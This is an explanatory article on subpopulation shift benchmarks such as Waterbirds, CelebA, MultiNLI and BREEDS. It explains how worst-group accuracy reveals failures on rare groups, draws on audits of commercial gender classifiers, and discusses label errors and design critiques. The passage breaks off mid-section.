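# Subpopulation shift benchmarks and worst-group accuracy

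## Groups, averages and the failures an average can hide

Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of different groups between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it is later used on. A model that classifies photographs, sentences or medical scans can have high overall accuracy and still misclassify most examples from a rare group. If that group becomes more common, those errors lower overall accuracy much more. Researchers have built benchmarks to expose such failures, and they most often report worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group where it performs worst.

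### Classes, attributes and groups

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as waterbird and landbird. Developers split their labelled examples into three sets. They fit the model on the training set, use its scores on the validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and measure the finished model on the test set, which should play no part in the earlier steps.

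Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model with the smallest average loss over the training examples. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Every example counts equally, so a model can greatly reduce the average loss while learning little about a kind of example that makes up 1% of the training set.

An attribute is a property of the input other than its class, such as the background of a photograph. Attributes cause trouble when they correlate with a class in the training data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In MultiNLI, a widely used crowdsourced dataset, negation words such as "never" and "nothing" appear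 disproportionately in the contradictions. A model can get many of these pairs right by spotting the negation word, without comparing the two sentences. It will tend to fail on contradictions that contain no such word, and on sentences that contain one but do follow from the other sentence. A correlation that holds in the training data but may not hold in use is called a spurious correlation.

One has to score the affected examples separately to see the failure. Sagawa and colleagues form groups by combining each class with each value of the attribute. MultiNLI has three classes and two attribute values (negation word or none), which gives six groups. In the smallest, the second sentence follows from the first and a negation word is present. This group has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, about 0.7%. A group with few training examples is called a minority group, and the spurious correlation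 usually fails in such groups, as it does here. Groups can also be defined without the class. A fairness auditor, for example, may define them by age or skin type alone.

### How much a rare group can move an average

Suppose the test data fall into k groups that do not overlap. Write p₁, …, pₖ for their shares of the data, which add up to 1, and a₁, …, aₖ for the model's accuracy on each. The average accuracy is then

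average accuracy = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₖaₖ.

If one group has share p of the test set and accuracy a, and the remaining examples have accuracy r, the average accuracy is (1 − p)r + pa, which equals r − p(r − a). Since r − a cannot exceed 1, the group can lower the average by at most p. A group that makes up 1% of the test set can therefore lower the average by at most one percentage point, even if the model gets every example in it wrong.

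The bound also limits what a good average can guarantee about a group. A model with an average accuracy of 97% errs on 3% of the examples, so it could be wrong on every example in a group that makes up 3% or less of the data. For a larger group with share p of the data, accuracy is at least 1 − (1 − A)/p, where A is the average accuracy. If the average is 97%, accuracy on a group with a tenth of the data could still be as low as 70%.

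Average accuracy can mislead someone choosing between two models. Suppose a hospital wants software that flags signs of disease in its scans, 99% of which come from the main scanner and 1% from a portable machine. Model A is right on 97% of scans from the main scanner and 40% of those from the portable machine. Model B is right on 96% and 90%, respectively.

| | Ordinary scans (99%) | Portable scans (1%) | Average accuracy | Errors in 10,000 scans |
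|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 97% | 40% | 96.4% | 297 + 60 = 357 |
| Model B | 96% | 90% | 95.9% | 396 + 10 = 406 |

Anyone who goes by the average picks A, which makes 49 fewer errors in 10,000 scans. That advantage comes entirely from the common group, and A is wrong on more than half of the portable scans. The ranking also depends on portable scans being only 1% of the total. B has the higher average once they exceed about 2% (one in 51). If the same models were used at a hospital where portable scans make up a fifth of the total, A's average would drop to 85.6% and B's to 94.8%.

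When Sagawa and colleagues applied standard training to Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird, the model scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. On CelebA, where the task is to tell blond from dark hair in pictures of celebrities, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The worst-group score on CelebA is lower than random guessing between the two classes would give, as one might expect if the model relies on a correlation that is misleading for that group. Both models classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in their worst group correctly, so the weakness appeared only on held-out data.

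### An audit of commercial gender classifiers

The best-known case outside the laboratory is *Gender Shades*, an audit by Buolamwini and Gebru (2018). In April and May 2017 they tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face as male or female. None of the companies reported in its documentation how well its classifier did on existing gender benchmarks.

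The auditors found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing collection of faces and 86.2% of another. They therefore assembled their own collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for the high share of women in parliament and for the range of skin types. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the auditors counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker. Dividing people by both skin type and gender gave four groups of roughly similar size.

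| | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of portraits | 100% | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |
| Microsoft, accuracy | 93.7% | 79.2% | 94.0% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Face++, accuracy | 90.0% | 65.5% | 99.3% | 94.0% | 99.2% |
| IBM, accuracy | 87.9% | 65.3% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 99.7% |

Weighting Microsoft's four group accuracies by each group's share of the faces gives its overall accuracy of 93.7%, and the same calculation works for IBM. The published Face++ figures do not quite reconcile, since its group accuracies imply 90.8% overall. Every service did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates from 20.8% to 34.7%. Splitting the faces by only one attribute would have understated this. Microsoft's service erred on 10.7% of women and 12.9% of darker-skinned people, but on 20.8% of darker-skinned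 women. For Face++, splitting by skin type alone would also have hidden that darker-skinned men were the group it classified best.

The audit also shows how much an average depends on the make-up of the test set. One of the two older collections, IJB-A, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, was 59.4% lighter-skinned men and only 4.4% darker-skinned women. If the group accuracies in the table had held there, Microsoft's average would have risen to 97.8% and IBM's from 87.9% to 94.9%, without any change to either company's system.

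The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the 437 South African portraits, which had comparable resolution and the widest spread of skin types. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this subset and no one else, so image quality does not explain the whole gap. The remaining cause is less clear because the companies had not described their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge that skin type may stand in for facial geometry or ways of presenting gender that were rare in that data.

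All three companies released new versions within months. By August 2018, the gap in error between the best and worst groups on the same portraits had shrunk from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Both companies' overall error had also fallen. Face++ had narrowed its gap to 3.6 points. Amazon's service, which the first audit had left out, misclassified 31.4% of the darker-skinned women.

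Later audits with other photographs have found the same pattern. For *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues (2024) collected 6,579 pictures of cricketers from eight countries, 86% of them men, and ran them through Microsoft's, Amazon's and Face++'s services. Microsoft's service classified 98.2% of all the pictures correctly, but only 88.4% of those of women from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and the West Indies. For the same women, Amazon's service scored 82.1% and Face++'s scored 61.3%. These women appear in only 369 of the pictures (5.6%). Weighting the published group results by the number of pictures in each group gives Face++ an average of about 96.6%. Its 61.3% score is hard to reconcile with the small gap of August 2018. Either the improvement on the parliamentary portraits did not carry over to other faces or the cricketers' pictures were harder, and the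 two audits do not show which.

Disparities also appear in general-purpose models, though some of the measurements rest on small samples. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, Elobaid (2026) tested four systems that accept text, images, audio and video. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, correctly identified the gender of 94.2% of women and 99.2% of men in one set of images. With 120 samples per group, that is seven errors for women and one for men. Another of the four, Gemma 3n, did slightly better on women than on men. The gap was wider when the models had to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Gemini was right 90.0% of the time overall and 80.1% of the time for Asian women, its worst group. Gemma 3n and Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal did worst on Indian women, at 64.2% and 55.0%.

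Every such audit depends on which groups its designers thought to separate and which labels they had. The commercial services of 2017 and the labels on the parliamentary portraits both used only two genders. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) describes a 2019 audit by Scheuerman and colleagues, in which commercial services did consistently worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary genders at all. A test set with only two gender labels cannot reveal that failure.

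Splitting data by several attributes at once can reveal failures that single attributes hide, but each added attribute multiplies the number of groups and leaves fewer examples in each. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, describe a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its error varied much more between groups when they split the patients by both age and race than by either alone. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, crossed age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone in a collection of 10,318 photographs of people who had consented, which gave 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each. They confirmed known biases in a range of vision models and reported lower performance on older people, which they say earlier work had not documented. But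 nine images are far too few to measure accuracy on a single group. In medical imaging, the group a model does worst on may have no label in the data at all.

### When the mix changes

The hospital with more portable scans is an instance of the model that underlies most of this field. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the source, the distribution that supplies the training data, and the target, the distribution on which the model will have to perform, as two mixtures of the same groups:

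source = α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + … + αₖPₖ

target = β₁P₁ + β₂P₂ + … + βₖPₖ

Here P₁ is the distribution of examples within the first group, and so on. The weights α and β are the groups' shares, and each set adds up to 1. Only the weights differ between source and target. For example, waterbirds on land look the same in both but make up a larger share of one.

A fixed model therefore keeps the same accuracy on each group, apart from sampling error, and its average accuracy on the target is the sum over groups of β times group accuracy. Depending on the mix, that average can lie anywhere between the lowest and highest group accuracy. Model A from the hospital example could average anywhere from 40% to 97%, and Model B anywhere from 90% to 96%. The main argument for reporting the lowest group accuracy is that the average cannot fall below it, whatever the mix.

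Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound only if the examples within each group stay the same and every group is listed. If a new portable machine makes the pictures in one group grainier, the old accuracy on that group is no longer a lower bound. Li and colleagues remove the need to list the groups. They write the population as aQ + (1 − a)Q′, where Q is any subpopulation whose share a is at least some chosen minimum, and look for the Q on which the model does worst.

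A test average gives no warning of failures that become common only after release. Yang and colleagues call robustness to shifts in the data critical to deploying models safely, citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016).

Shares can differ between source and target in several ways. To tell them apart, Yang and colleagues suppose that each input x consists of core features c, which identify the class wherever they occur, and attributes a, which do not. Bayes' rule then splits the probability of class y into three factors:

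P(y | x) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] × [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] × P(y)

They take the first factor, the evidence from the core features, to be the same in source and target. The second is the evidence from the attributes, and the third is how common the class is. A model that has absorbed the second and third factors from its training data will carry them over to a target where they no longer hold. This yields four basic kinds of shift:

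- In a spurious correlation, an attribute goes along with a class in training but not in the target, so that its presence makes the model too confident of that class.
- In attribute imbalance, some values of an attribute are much rarer than others in training but not in the target, and the model is less confident on examples that have the rare values.
- In class imbalance, some classes are much rarer than others in training but not in the target, which tilts the model's predictions towards the common ones.
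- In attribute generalisation, some values of an attribute are absent from training and present in the target, so that the model has to get by on core features alone.

Real data sets often combine several of these. Yang and colleagues class Waterbirds under the first three, and CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, under attribute and class imbalance. The smallest group in CheXpert has 506 of the 167,093 training images, or 0.3%, which is less than a third of the portable machine's share in the invented hospital.

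## Waterbirds, CelebA and other benchmarks with rare groups

When data is simply collected, nobody controls how often an attribute occurs with a class. Sagawa and colleagues assembled the Waterbirds images themselves, so they could choose how often each kind of bird appeared in its usual habitat. For CelebA and MultiNLI, they divided existing data into groups. Most later work on rare groups uses at least one of these three datasets.

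### Building Waterbirds

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 species that includes an outline of every bird. Sagawa and colleagues labeled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and terns) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They then used the outlines to cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of pictures of locations. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests.

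In the training set they put 95% of the birds in each class on the matching background and the other 5% on the wrong one. With 4,795 training images, this gives four groups of very unequal size:

| | On land | On water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 (73.0%) | 184 (3.8%) | 3,682 |
| Waterbirds | 56 (1.2%) | 1,057 (22.0%) | 1,113 |

Waterbirds on land are rare because waterbirds are the smaller class and few of them appear on land. The background is a very good clue to the class in this set, since 98.4% of the birds on land are landbirds and 85.2% of the birds on water are waterbirds. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) prints the counts under the wrong labels, so that waterbirds appear to be the larger class. *Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings* (2023) labels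 them correctly.

The validation set has 1,199 images and the test set 5,794. In both, half the birds of each class are on land and half on water. With the training proportions, the validation set would have had only about 14 waterbirds on land and the test set about 68, too few to measure accuracy on that group well. Sagawa and colleagues could balance the backgrounds only because they made the images themselves, and they had no way to produce more images of blond men for CelebA.

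The balanced validation set also makes Waterbirds easier than ordinary practice, as its creators acknowledge. When a developer sets aside part of the available data for validation, that part has the same skew as the training set, which makes choosing settings by worst-group accuracy harder and noisier.

Because the test set is balanced, half of its birds are in the wrong habitat, compared with one in twenty in the training set. Overall test accuracy therefore does not estimate how well the model does on data like its training data. Sagawa and colleagues instead measure accuracy on each group separately and average the four results, weighting each by the group's share of the training set.

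### A classifier that reads only the background

Consider a classifier that ignores the bird altogether and answers "landbird" whenever it detects a forest and "waterbird" whenever it detects water. Assume that it never mistakes one kind of scene for the other. It is then right on every bird in its usual habitat and wrong on every other bird. Its reweighted average is

0.730 × 100% + 0.038 × 0% + 0.220 × 100% + 0.012 × 0% = 95.0%.

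The same classifier scores exactly 50% on the test set as it stands, because half of each class is on the wrong background. Its worst-group accuracy is 0%. All three numbers come from the same predictions on the same images, so anyone comparing Waterbirds averages across papers has to check which average each paper reports.

Standard training reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds in 2019, only 2.3 percentage points more than a classifier would get from the background alone.

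### CelebA, MultiNLI, CivilComments and MetaShift

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels for each face. The benchmark uses the blond hair label as the class and the "Male" label as the attribute. Of the 162,770 training images, 71,629 show non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. The validation and test sets have roughly the same proportions. *ExMap* (2024) reports 182 blond men in the validation set and 180 in the test set, so a single test image changes the accuracy on that group by more than half a percentage point.

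For MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task with the negation words, Sagawa and colleagues had to make a new split. The official test set was available only through online leaderboards, which would not have let them score each group. They pooled the public data and put 50% into training, 20% into validation and 30% into test, with large validation and test sets so that the rare groups would have enough examples. A pair counts as containing negation if "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" occurs in its second sentence. The training counts are:

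| | No negation | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 |
| Entailment (the second sentence follows) | 67,376 | 1,521 |
| Neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 |

The task in CivilComments is to recognise toxic comments from online forums. Its attributes record whether a comment mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBT, Black, white, Christian, Muslim or another religion. For some of their training, Idrissi and colleagues use a coarse version with a single attribute for whether any identity is mentioned. This version has 148,186 non-toxic comments without an identity and 90,337 with one, and 12,731 toxic comments without an identity and 17,784 with one. Comments that mention an identity are about twice as likely to be toxic (16.4% against 7.9%), and a model that learns this association may flag harmless comments because they mention an identity. Yang and colleagues keep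 the eight identities separate and train on 148,304 comments, with 1,003 in the smallest group. A group score for CivilComments is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the comments were grouped.

Liang and Zou (2022) built *MetaShift* from Visual Genome, a collection of ordinary photographs, each with a list of the objects in it. For each class, such as cats, they gathered the pictures that share a second label, which produced sets like "cat with sink" and "cat with fence", and dropped the very small sets. This left 12,868 sets across 410 classes, with about 200 pictures each on average. Many sets overlap, since a picture of a cat in a bathroom may show both a sink and a faucet. Liang and Zou measure the overlap of two sets by dividing the number of shared pictures by the size of the smaller set. They link the sets that overlap enough into a network and use it to calculate how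 far apart any two sets are. To create a subpopulation shift, one samples training and test data from the same sets in different proportions, then removes from the training data any picture that is also in the test data.

The version of MetaShift used in most comparisons is much smaller. Its 2,276 training images show cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors. Yang and colleagues count 789 images in the largest group and 196 in the smallest. The smallest group is therefore 8.6% of the training set, about seven times the share that waterbirds on land have in Waterbirds.

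The benchmarks also differ in how much the attribute helps predict the class, which the size of the smallest group does not show. For data distributed like the training data, the group counts give the highest accuracy a classifier could reach using only the attribute and the accuracy it would get by always predicting the most common class.

| | Smallest group | Always the most common class | Best rule using only the attribute |
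|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 76.8% | 95.0% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| MultiNLI | 0.7% | 33.4% | 38.1% |
| CivilComments, coarse version | 4.7% | 88.7% | 88.7% |

Waterbirds is the only one of the four benchmarks in which the attribute nearly solves the task by itself. In CelebA, someone who knew only the person's gender would do best to answer "not blond" every time, since most of the women are not blond either. Gender can mislead a model only in combination with the hair's appearance, presumably by changing the answer in doubtful cases. In MultiNLI, a negation word is strong evidence of a contradiction (76% of the pairs that have one are contradictions), but only 7% of pairs have one. Yang and colleagues class MultiNLI under attribute imbalance alone, not as a spurious correlation. A method that does well on Waterbirds keeps a model from relying on a clue that is almost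 always present and almost always right, and there is little reason to expect it to do equally well on the other three.

### What standard training scores

Most papers take their baseline scores from the 2019 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues. They trained ResNet-50, a common image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, a language model, on MultiNLI. Both networks were pretrained on other data, then trained until they fitted the new training set almost perfectly. Two years later, Idrissi and colleagues repeated standard training with the same two kinds of network but searched much more thoroughly for good settings. For each data set, they tried 50 random combinations and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

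| Standard training | Average, 2019 | Worst group, 2019 | Worst group, tuned by Idrissi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 85.5% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 79.7% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | 67.6% |

On CivilComments, tuned standard training reached 61.3%. The improvement on the two image benchmarks is very large and required no change to the training objective. It did require group labels, because without them nobody can tell which settings do best on the worst group.

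The 2019 paper shows how much the settings matter. After one pass through the Waterbirds training images, the standard model averaged 93.8% and got 6.7% on its worst group, close to what the background-only classifier would score. In *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) reran standard training on Waterbirds and got between 65.7% and 80.1% on the worst group, depending on choices such as whether they randomly altered the training images and when they stopped training. Without pretraining on other images, worst-group accuracy never exceeded 23.5%.

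Published worst-group accuracies for standard training on Waterbirds range from under 7% to over 85%, so a new method can look impressive or pointless depending on which figure it is compared with. The 60.0% is best read as the result of one training setup.

### Several spurious attributes at once

The benchmarks above mostly test whether a model can resist one misleading clue, but real pictures contain many. UrbanCars, which dates from 2023, has two by design. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) describes the set-up, in which a model must tell urban cars from country cars. Each picture consists of a car and a second object pasted onto an urban or rural background. The second object is typical of one of the two places, such as a traffic light or a cow. With two kinds each of car, background and object, there are eight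 groups.

According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), the second object matches the car in 95% of training pictures, independently of the background. If the background matches equally often, both match the car in 90.25% of the pictures, exactly one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. With 4,000 training pictures of each kind of car, ten would show a country car on a city street beside a traffic light, and ten would show a city car with a country background and a country object.

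The two clues together reduce accuracy far more than their separate effects would suggest. In the experiments of *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a ResNet-50 with standard training was 98.5% accurate on data like its training data. Its accuracy fell by 8.3 percentage points when only the background was misleading and by 10.1 when only the object was. When both were misleading it fell by 61.4 points, compared with about 18 if the separate effects had simply added up. Worst-group accuracy was 20.0%. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports a similar result for standard training, with accuracy of 97.6% on average and 28.4% on the worst group.

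A likely explanation is that one correct clue, together with the car itself, usually outweighs one wrong clue. Splitting by only one attribute would have understated the failure, as in the audit of gender classifiers.

Because the pictures come in layers, experimenters can also change only one layer at a time. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, swapping only the background changed 22.9% of the standard model's predictions, and swapping only the object changed 18.0%. This is more direct evidence that a model uses the background than comparing accuracy on different sets of pictures, which may differ in other ways.

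Spawrious has only one kind of attribute, the background, but more classes and a harder test. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to generate 152,064 images of four dog breeds in six settings (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow). They varied the fur, pose and time of day in the prompts, then captioned the images with another program and discarded those whose captions lacked keywords such as "dog".

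The benchmark comes in two forms, each at three levels of difficulty. In the one-to-one form, each breed has its own background in training. That background appears in 97% of the breed's pictures in one half of the training data and 87% in the other half, and the remaining pictures of all breeds share a common background. At test time, each breed appears only on a background that belonged to another breed, except that corgis in the medium version appear on snow, which is in no training picture. In the many-to-many form, pairs of breeds go with pairs of backgrounds. In the hardest version, for example, bulldogs and dachshunds are always on beaches or snow in training, and labradors and corgis are always in mountains or deserts. The pairs swap backgrounds at test time. A classifier that used only the background would score 0% on the hardest version of either form.

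Every Spawrious test picture combines a breed and a background that never occurred together in training, so the test data has no minority group and scores are accuracies over the whole test set. Standard training of a ResNet-18 got 72.2% on the easiest one-to-one version and 47.0% on the hardest many-to-many version, where guessing would give 25%. None of the methods that Lynch and colleagues tried passed 70% on the hardest version, even with the larger ResNet-50. They had complained that Waterbirds left little room for improvement, with methods already above 90% on its worst group, and their benchmark left more. But they set the difficulty levels by checking how standard training performed, and they offer no theory of why one combination of breeds and backgrounds is harder than another.

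### Wrong labels and pasted birds

In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) identified two kinds of error in Waterbirds. Some of the Places scenes already contained birds, so a picture labelled "landbird" might also show a waterbird. Some landbirds were also labelled "waterbird" because of similarities between species names. They removed the pictures with the first kind of error, corrected the labels for the second and published the corrected dataset.

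The second error may have come from a simple text search for "tern", the name of a seabird. A species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still marks the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as water birds. All three live on land, but their names contain "tern". If these species have about as many photographs as the average CUB species, they make up around 6% of the pictures labelled as waterbirds. A person who identified every bird correctly would then score no more than about 94% on waterbirds on land. A trained network could score higher, but only by learning the wrong label from the training pictures of the same species.

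The effect of the errors on published results is less clear. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report that standard training reached 80.8% on the worst group of the corrected data, and compare this with the 60% from 2019, but the training settings differed as well as the labels. Joshi and colleagues got 80.1% with standard training on Waterbirds, and Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5%. Neither paper mentions any corrections. Better settings could therefore account for the whole improvement. To isolate the effect of the labels, someone would have to train the same model with the same settings on both versions.

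Some CUB photographs are mislabeled too. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) describes a version with corrected species labels, which leaves out 119 images whose true species was not among CUB's 200. Most of these errors probably don't affect Waterbirds, since confusing two kinds of gull does not change whether the bird is a waterbird.

A more basic complaint is that the pictures are collages. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) calls Waterbirds a synthetic benchmark. Joshi and colleagues find Waterbirds and CelebA too simple, each with two classes and one spurious attribute that is easy to learn. They make the same criticism of Spawrious and the UrbanCars work, although UrbanCars has two such attributes. *MiMu* (2025) objects that the misleading elements in UrbanCars always have the same size and position, whereas real ones would vary.

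Artificial pictures let researchers control what varies. Nobody could have balanced the Waterbirds test set, or swapped the background behind an UrbanCars car, using photographs from the web. The results also do not depend on forests and lakes in particular. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) made a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds and measured the same difficulty. Collages are therefore a good way to test whether a model relies on backgrounds, but they give less reason to expect the size of the failure to carry over to real photographs, where the setting also affects the light, the animal's pose and how much of it is visible.

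Collages also come with information that real data lack. Waterbirds includes the exact outline of every bird, and a method that uses the outlines to separate bird from background may not be usable on datasets without them. *Automated Background Swapping* therefore leaves the outlines out of its main experiments and instead uses rough markings of the birds in 287 pictures, which took an annotator a little over four hours to make.

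### The labels in CelebA

CelebA's hair-colour labels are unreliable. *SpurLens* (2025) tested whether Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, could identify blond hair. Its answers matched the labels for 96.6% of blond men and 98.3% of blond women, but for only 81.7% of the other men and 74.8% of the other women. In many of the mismatched cases, people could not determine the hair colour. *SpurLens* concludes that the remaining gaps between men and women on this benchmark mean little. The model did worst on women who are not blond, the largest group in CelebA's training data, which suggests that the model and the annotators used different thresholds for "blond".

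Hair colour in these photographs also correlates with attributes other than gender. *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) reports that more than 8% of the people who are not blond are bald or wear a hat, compared with about 0.05% of blond people. Wavy hair is more than one and a half times as common among blond people as among the rest. A model could rely on any of these attributes, and splitting the pictures by gender alone would not reveal it.

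The "Male" label has drawn a different kind of objection because it allows only two values, which people other than those pictured assigned from the photographs. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) uses the label but acknowledges that a binary description of gender is unrepresentative and can do harm, and that self-reported gender would be preferable. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) treats the two values as categories of perception and says that its findings do not extend to gender identity, non-binary people or biological sex.

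One can answer that the benchmark needs only a visible attribute that correlates with hair colour, so it only matters how a face looks to others. Training may not even need the gender label. Sagawa and colleagues replaced it with the label for wearing lipstick and four unrelated labels, then trained a model to do well on the worst of the resulting 64 groups. Its accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the gender label and 37.8% with standard training. They still used the gender label to measure this result. The answer also covers only the narrow claim that a hair-colour classifier relies on masculine or feminine appearance. Researchers who present CelebA scores as evidence of fairness between men and women are making a larger claim, and the objection still applies to it because the labels do not record how the people in the photographs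 identify.

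## BREEDS and other benchmarks with subpopulations absent from training

Waterbirds has only 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land, but a training method can give them extra weight. Reweighting is impossible when a group is missing from the training data. Spawrious creates this situation by moving dog breeds to backgrounds they never had in training. BREEDS, an older benchmark, changes the animals or objects instead. For example, a model learns "dog" from some breeds and must then recognise other breeds as dogs.

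### Building a BREEDS task

The pictures in *BREEDS* come from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 narrow classes, many of them single species or breeds. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) merged related classes into broader superclasses and kept the original classes as subclasses. The model learns to predict only the superclass. ImageNet's labels already record each picture's subclass, so nobody has to annotate groups. The source and target pictures also come from the same collection, which largely rules out differences in how they were gathered as a cause of any drop in accuracy.

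Merging classes requires a hierarchy, and ImageNet's comes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning rather than by what they look like when pictured. WordNet groups umbrellas and roofs as "coverings", for example, although they look nothing alike. Its branch for dogs is 25 times as large as its branch for cats, so two nodes at the same depth may differ greatly in how specific they are. A node can also have several parents, which would put the same picture in two classes. Santurkar and colleagues corrected the hierarchy by hand. They deleted nodes that carry no visual information, collapsed unnecessary levels, inserted dummy parents to push nodes down to the right depth, and attached orphaned nodes to new parents. They also dropped some ImageNet classes that did not fit anywhere. In the corrected hierarchy, every node has one parent, and nodes at the same depth are about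 equally specific.

The remaining steps are automatic. One picks a depth, and the nodes at that depth become the superclasses. A program draws the same number of subclasses at random for each superclass, leaves out superclasses that have too few, and splits the drawn subclasses at random into a source half and a target half. Santurkar and colleagues made four tasks this way:

| Task | Part of the hierarchy | Depth | Superclasses | Subclasses in each | ImageNet classes used |
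|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | everything | 3 | 13 | 20 | 260 |
| Entity-30 | everything | 4 | 30 | 8 | 240 |
| Living-17 | living things | 5 | 17 | 4 | 68 |
| Non-living-26 | non-living things | 5 | 26 | 4 | 104 |

Living-17 is the smallest. Each of its 17 superclasses has four subclasses, two for training and two for testing. Five of them are:

| Superclass | In training | In testing |
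|---|---|---|
| Dog | bloodhound, Pekinese | Great Pyrenees, papillon |
| Wolf | coyote, red wolf | white wolf, timber wolf |
| Bear | sloth bear, American black bear | polar bear, brown bear |
| Ape | gibbon, orangutan | gorilla, chimpanzee |
| Butterfly | sulphur butterfly, admiral | cabbage butterfly, ringlet |

If the only bears in the training set are black or dark brown, the network therefore has to recognise a white one at test time. It also has to distinguish a white wolf from a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog, when neither appeared in training.

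Some superclasses are still odd after the repair. "Fruit" in Entity-30 consists of strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and Granny Smith apples in training, and of buckeyes, acorns and two classes of corn in testing. "Footwear" includes a swimsuit in training and a knee pad in testing, while "Carnivore" is nearly all dogs in both. Santurkar and colleagues report that the loss of accuracy varies widely across superclasses, and they acknowledge that some superclasses may be broader than others.

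How subclasses are split between source and target matters as much as how they are grouped into classes. Besides random splits, Santurkar and colleagues made easier ones, in which source and target subclasses are close relatives in the hierarchy, and harder ones, in which they are far apart. Source accuracy hardly changed, but target accuracy was considerably lower with the harder splits. A Living-17 score is therefore specific to one random split of the subclasses.

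The `robustness` software library offers all these choices as settings, and its walkthrough, *Creating BREEDS subpopulation shift benchmarks*, explains them. However, the walkthrough's example code builds the target image loader from the source dataset. Anyone who copied that line unchanged would measure accuracy on subclasses the model had trained on and find no drop.

### How well people do

Such a benchmark is only fair if the training subclasses give enough information to recognise the test subclasses. To check this, Santurkar and colleagues hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each worker saw two unnamed groups of 20 pictures, drawn from the training subclasses of two superclasses, and then sorted 12 new pictures into the groups. The new pictures came from the test subclasses or, as a control, from the training subclasses. Each superclass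 was paired with three others, and three workers did each task, paid at $0.15 per task.

The workers lost little accuracy on the unfamiliar subclasses, and on Entity-30 and Living-17 the difference was within the margin of error. They also did better on all four tasks than on comparable ones built from the unrepaired WordNet, which supports the manual repairs. Santurkar and colleagues tested their best network, a DenseNet-121, on the same kinds of pairs. It was more accurate than the workers on source pictures but less accurate on target pictures.

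Withholding the names of the groups was meant to stop the workers from using what they already knew, but it is very unlikely to have worked for a group of dogs. Someone who sees 20 bloodhounds and Pekinese recognises them as dogs, and has very likely seen a Great Pyrenees before. The study therefore shows that the superclasses make visual sense to people, but it cannot show that people generalise better than networks from the same examples.

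### What the 2020 experiments found

Santurkar and colleagues trained six kinds of network on the source subclasses and tested them on both halves. To compare models that start from different levels, they used relative accuracy, which is target accuracy divided by source accuracy. The results for ResNet-50 were:

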